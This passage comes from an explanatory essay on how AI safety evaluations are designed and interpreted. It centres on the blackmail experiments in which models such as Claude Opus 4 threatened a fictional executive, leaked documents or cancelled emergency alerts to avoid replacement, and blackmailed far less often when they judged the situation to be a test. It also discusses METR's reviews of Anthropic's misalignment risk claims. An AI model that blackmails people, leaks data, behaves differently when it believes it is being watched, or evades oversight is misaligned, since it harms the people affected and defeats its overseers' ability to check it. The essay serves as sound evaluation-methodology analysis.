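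Summerfield and colleagues also object to reading human motives into a model's text. Anthropic described the models as willing to "intentionally take potentially harmful actions in pursuit of their goals". The critics compare a model to an actor playing a gangster. Even if the performance is convincing, the audience learns little from it about how the actor behaves offstage. A model's written reasoning isn't conclusive evidence of motive, because it may not reflect the process that produced the action.

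The objection that the model was only playing a role weakens predictions about its behaviour more than it weakens the claim that the behaviour is possible. An agent with a real email account would send a real threat even if it was playing a role. For a similar reason, Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count misconduct even when the model suspects a simulation. But if the model resorted to blackmail because cues in the scenario led it to play a role, then to predict real behaviour, evaluators would need to know how often those cues occur in real offices.

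The researchers' main defence is that they were looking for possible failures. They wanted an early warning, did not expect such scenarios to be common, and knew of no similar cases in real use at the time. They also acknowledge that placing so many important facts together may have encouraged the models to use all of them, much as an audience expects a gun shown in the first act to be fired later.

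The online essay *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* supports this defence, arguing that researchers need to try unusual situations, even unlikely ones, to learn which ones lead a model to do harm. But it overstates the evidence by putting every model's blackmail rate above 80%, when only five of the 16 exceeded that figure. More usefully, it suggests recording how long people take to bring out a behaviour. A scenario that works at the first attempt is more worrying than one that works only after hundreds of revisions.

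The defence succeeds for the claim that models can do this. Car makers similarly crash cars into walls to find out what breaks, not to estimate how often drivers hit walls. But readers who see a figure such as 96% in a headline will probably take it as a forecast.

### Why answers to questions are weaker evidence

A questionnaire can't even show that an agent is capable of a harmful act, because the model only chooses or writes an answer. TrustLLM, a widely cited collection of tests, tells a model that it is babysitting and asks it to choose between keeping the child safe and exposing them to something potentially lethal. A model that picks the safe answer shows that it can recognise what the evaluators consider right.

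Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young identify two assumptions behind using such answers to judge the safety of agents: that a model's answers match what it would do when a scaffold gives it tools, and that its behaviour in some real situations generalises to the others it will encounter. Every behavioural test needs some version of the second assumption, but observing an agent at work makes the first much less necessary.

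Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt the first assumption because an agent differs from a model answering a questionnaire in what it reads, what it can do, how its surroundings respond, and how it processes all this. A model answering a questionnaire usually picks from a few listed options. An agent that can use a keyboard and mouse could in principle do anything a remote worker can, including things the evaluators did not think to list. Questionnaires also rely on the model to predict its own behaviour and report it accurately. They see the same weakness in training methods, since teaching a model to give good answers may not teach an agent to act well.

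Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's argument still allows that questionnaires could serve as a quick first check, provided the answers predict how models act in realistic agent tests. Researchers could find out by giving many models both. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that whether the answers predict the actions is an open empirical question.

The main blackmail experiments were more realistic than a questionnaire but less realistic than a working office. The models received the relevant emails in one block of text, but nobody listed blackmail as an option, and the models wrote the threats themselves. The desktop demonstration shows that at least one model would also look for the emails and send the message, but it doesn't show how often that would happen.

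### Comparing one model with another

A simulated test can rank models correctly even if it is wrong about how often they would misbehave in real use. If a scenario doubles every model's rate of blackmail, for example, the rates are wrong but the order is right. The order may also be wrong if a flaw in the test affects some models more than others.

Opus 4 blackmailed Johnson ten times as often as Qwen3-235B, a gap far too large to be due to chance. But in the blueprint scenario, Qwen3-235B leaked the documents in 76% of runs and Opus 4 in 57%. The results therefore support the claim that Opus 4 is more prone to blackmail in the first scenario, but not that it is the more dangerous model. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 had almost identical rates when Alex had a conflicting goal, but without that goal GPT-4.1's rate was 0% and DeepSeek-R1's was 66%.

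The researchers also put Claude models at a disadvantage by repeatedly revising the prompts to make Sonnet 3.6 and Opus 4 misbehave more, then using the revised prompts to test every model. They did not search for scenarios that would affect other companies' models more than Claude. A small addition to the standard prompt raised Llama 4 Maverick's blackmail rate from 0% to 12%. A fairer comparison would put the same effort into finding each model's weaknesses, or use scenarios that nobody had tuned on any of them.

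A model may also score badly because it misunderstood the situation. In a more extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room with dangerously little oxygen, and the agent could cancel the alert to the emergency services. The researchers first excluded any model that cancelled more than 1% of alerts when it had no conflict with the executive. Without this check, a model that cancelled alerts at random would have appeared to be trying to kill the executive. Ten models remained, and most cancelled the alert in the majority of runs when they had a motive.

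### Estimating a real rate

To forecast how often an agent would blackmail people in use, evaluators need to know both how often it would meet a situation like Johnson's and what it would do there:

rate per session = chance that the situation arises × chance that the agent then blackmails someone

If one session in a million gave an agent a compromising secret and no other way to avoid imminent replacement, even a 96% blackmail rate would produce only about one case of blackmail per million sessions. Other situations could also lead to blackmail, and the study doesn't show how common any of these situations are. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) make the same point about tests of ability in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. If a model answers 60% of the questions in a set correctly, evaluators can expect a similar score on more questions from that set,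 but this expectation doesn't extend to real tasks because they don't come from such a set.

The second part of the formula is also uncertain, because a model may act differently when the executive is real. To investigate this, the researchers told Opus 4 to decide before acting whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment, and ran this version 500 times.

| What Opus 4 stated | Runs | Blackmail rate |
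|---|---|---|
| The situation was real | 107 | 55.1% |
| It was an evaluation | 324 | 6.5% |
| Neither | 69 | Not given |

Anthropic concluded that its main results might understate how often models would misbehave in less artificial settings. This is possible, but the comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because the runs were grouped by whether Opus 4 called the situation real, not assigned at random. Whatever led Opus 4 to say this in a particular run may also have made it more likely to blackmail Johnson, even if its belief had no effect.

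The added instruction also changed the result. Even if Opus 4 had blackmailed Johnson in all 69 undecided runs, its overall rate would have been just under 30%, compared with at least 86% without the instruction. The researchers suggest that the model normally assumes it is in a real setting unless something prompts it to question this. That would explain much of the fall, but the rate in the runs it called real should then have been close to the original, and it was only 55.1%. Thinking about tests at all may have made the model more cautious. The researchers also warn that the model's stated belief may not have driven its behaviour.

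So none of these percentages estimates how often Opus 4 would blackmail a real executive. Evaluators can better defend a forecast when they know how far off earlier forecasts were, as with OpenAI's replayed conversations.

### Multiplying by a safety factor

Engineers allow for uncertainty by adding a margin. If a lift cable has to carry one tonne, they may choose one that can hold ten. Evaluators could likewise multiply a simulated failure rate by a safety factor before deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

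Suppose an office agent sends a confidential file to the wrong person in five of 50,000 simulated sessions, or one in 10,000. A company that expects 20,000 real sessions a week would forecast two leaks a week. With a safety factor of ten, it would plan for 20. If its staff can contain up to 25 leaks a week, the agent passes.

That decision depends entirely on the choice of ten. OpenAI's typical forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of about 1.5, which would give three leaks a week. Its worst underestimate was by a factor of about 21, which would give 42 leaks a week, and the agent would fail. Sampling error adds more uncertainty, because five observed leaks are compatible with a simulated rate about twice as high.

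A safety factor of 21 would cover the largest error seen so far, but it may be too small for leaks by an office agent. If OpenAI's 20 categories were a fair sample of all misbehaviour, the next category would have about a one in 21 chance of a larger error. But those categories covered faults in a chatbot, and an office agent's leaks may be much harder to simulate. Engineers can choose a margin for a cable because they have pulled similar cables until they snapped. Evaluators need an equivalent record of simulated and real rates for similar agents doing similar work.

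A safety factor is also useless when the simulated rate is zero, since ten times zero is zero. Evaluators can instead multiply the upper bound from the rule of three. If the agent had leaked nothing in 30,000 runs, the bound would be one in 10,000, and a factor of ten would raise it to one in 1,000. This still assumes that an agent prone to leaking would have leaked in some of the simulated runs. No multiplier can correct the result if the agent leaks files only when it is sure that nobody is testing it.

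A company can replace some of this guesswork with evidence by releasing the agent gradually. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining several kinds of evidence and testing in stages that slowly increase people's exposure to harm. The company could start with a large safety factor and few users, then reduce the factor if real leaks were about as common as the simulation had predicted. This approach works only for failures that the company can detect and contain.

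### Claiming that a behaviour will not occur

A simulated test with no instances of a behaviour can't show that the behaviour will never occur. No model blackmailed anyone in the versions without a threat or a conflicting goal, but by the rule of three, 100 such runs only put an upper limit of about 3% on each model's blackmail rate. They also don't measure the effect of motives left out of the test.

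Even a claim that a model lacks an ability can soon prove wrong. In an early test of whether models could exploit a common type of software flaw, GPT-4 Turbo succeeded 5% of the time. Barnett and Thiergart report that when other researchers gave the same model a better scaffold, it succeeded 71% of the time on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. The original test had understated the model's ability because it measured performance with only one set of tools.

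Barnett and Thiergart allow an exception in principle for misuse by people, which evaluators could rule out if they were better than any attacker at getting dangerous work out of the model. They might have that advantage if they could use a version without safety training, or retrain the model for the dangerous task. They would lose much of it if someone stole the model and could do the same. The argument doesn't extend to a model acting on its own, because the model might use abilities that no human tester had brought out. Tests that tempt a model to misbehave can reveal misconduct, but good behavior in them doesn't establish that the model is aligned.

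Evaluators can more easily defend a limited claim about what an agent can't do than a claim that it will behave well. An agent that has no way to send messages can't email a threat, however it behaves in tests. If an agent fails by a wide margin at every step of an attack, even with good tools and repeated attempts, that is reasonable evidence that it can't yet complete the attack. Evaluators need to recheck these claims whenever the company adds a permission, a tool or a new model.

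### METR's review of Anthropic's risk claim

A developer has to decide whether to use a model even though no single test can show that it is safe. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic tries to combine many kinds of evidence into one judgement. It concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the previous report rated this risk "very low".

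The argument rests on eight claims, including that the models probably don't have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across all their behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm. To support the claim about misalignment, Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models, experiments with training meant to produce bad behaviour, the way it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

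Several imperfect sources of evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds that a model is safe, and each of four findings is three times as likely if the model is safe as if it isn't. The odds that it is safe rise to 81 to one if the findings are independent, but may be little better than three to one if the same hidden behaviour could defeat all the tests behind them.

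In October 2026, three METR researchers published an outside assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk as of July, but they reached that view mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

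The reason the models were judged safe matters because limited ability protects only temporarily. If good alignment training made them safe, a more capable successor trained in the same way might be safe too. But if they were safe only because they could not do enough damage, the conclusion may not hold for the next model.

Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident their methods would detect a higher risk. Suppose they would have agreed with Anthropic 90% of the time if the risk was low and 60% of the time if it was higher. Their agreement would then raise the odds that the risk was low by a factor of only 1.5. Their review was fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

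Twice earlier in the year, METR had also accepted a conclusion but criticized the support for it. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but considered several of the supporting claims weak. It agreed partly because weeks of real use had passed without a major incident, which is better evidence about common failures than rare ones. In May, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the risk from automated research but found that the report's evidence did not establish it.

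Ajeya Cotra, a writer on AI risk, thinks it is too early to talk of outsiders "verifying" such claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she points out that companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to pass it. Cotra wants companies to publish more of the underlying evidence, so that standards don't have to rest on private judgement.

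### What a credible report should disclose

Readers can judge a simulated result only if they know how the evaluators produced it. Summerfield and colleagues recommend that researchers report how often a behaviour occurred alongside any striking example, describe the circumstances, include control conditions, and define what would count as evidence for their theory. Together with the problems described above, this suggests that a credible report should disclose:

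- which claim the evaluators are making, and about which models, tools and kinds of use
- how they found the scenario, including how many versions they tried and whether they revised it to make a particular model misbehave
- the full instructions and set-up, including any alternatives they closed off
- the number of runs, failures and exclusions, with the margin of error and the results of the control conditions
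- how they identified misconduct, and how often a person agreed with the automatic grader
- how often the model seemed to recognise the test, and how its behaviour differed when it did
- any comparison with real use, or a plain statement that none exists
- who paid for the work, and who could change or block the report

The blackmail study meets much of this standard. The researchers published their code, gave the number of runs, included controls and explained how they had steered the models towards blackmail. A careful summary of their best-known result would read: "In a scenario revised to encourage misconduct, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional executive in 96 of 100 runs. It did so in none of the control runs. We do not estimate how often this would happen in real use." The summary leaves out any claim that the model wanted to survive, because the experiment could not establish that.

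Evaluators can make a result more convincing by registering their prediction and planned analysis before the test, so that they can't choose a favourable measure afterwards. Summerfield and colleagues also suggest adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design an experiment together. The group accepts that running every possible control could delay a finding until newer models had made it out of date. An early report can still be useful if the evaluators label it as preliminary and limit its claims accordingly.

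Publishing every detail of a test isn't always wise, because the details could help attackers, end up in the training data of future models, or reveal companies' commercial secrets. Evaluators can withhold such material from the public and show it to outside reviewers, as long as they tell readers what is missing and whether the conclusions depend on it.

In November 2026, METR assessed how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. It includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Outsiders can't check METR's conclusions from the remaining evidence, but they can see how much they are being asked to take on trust.
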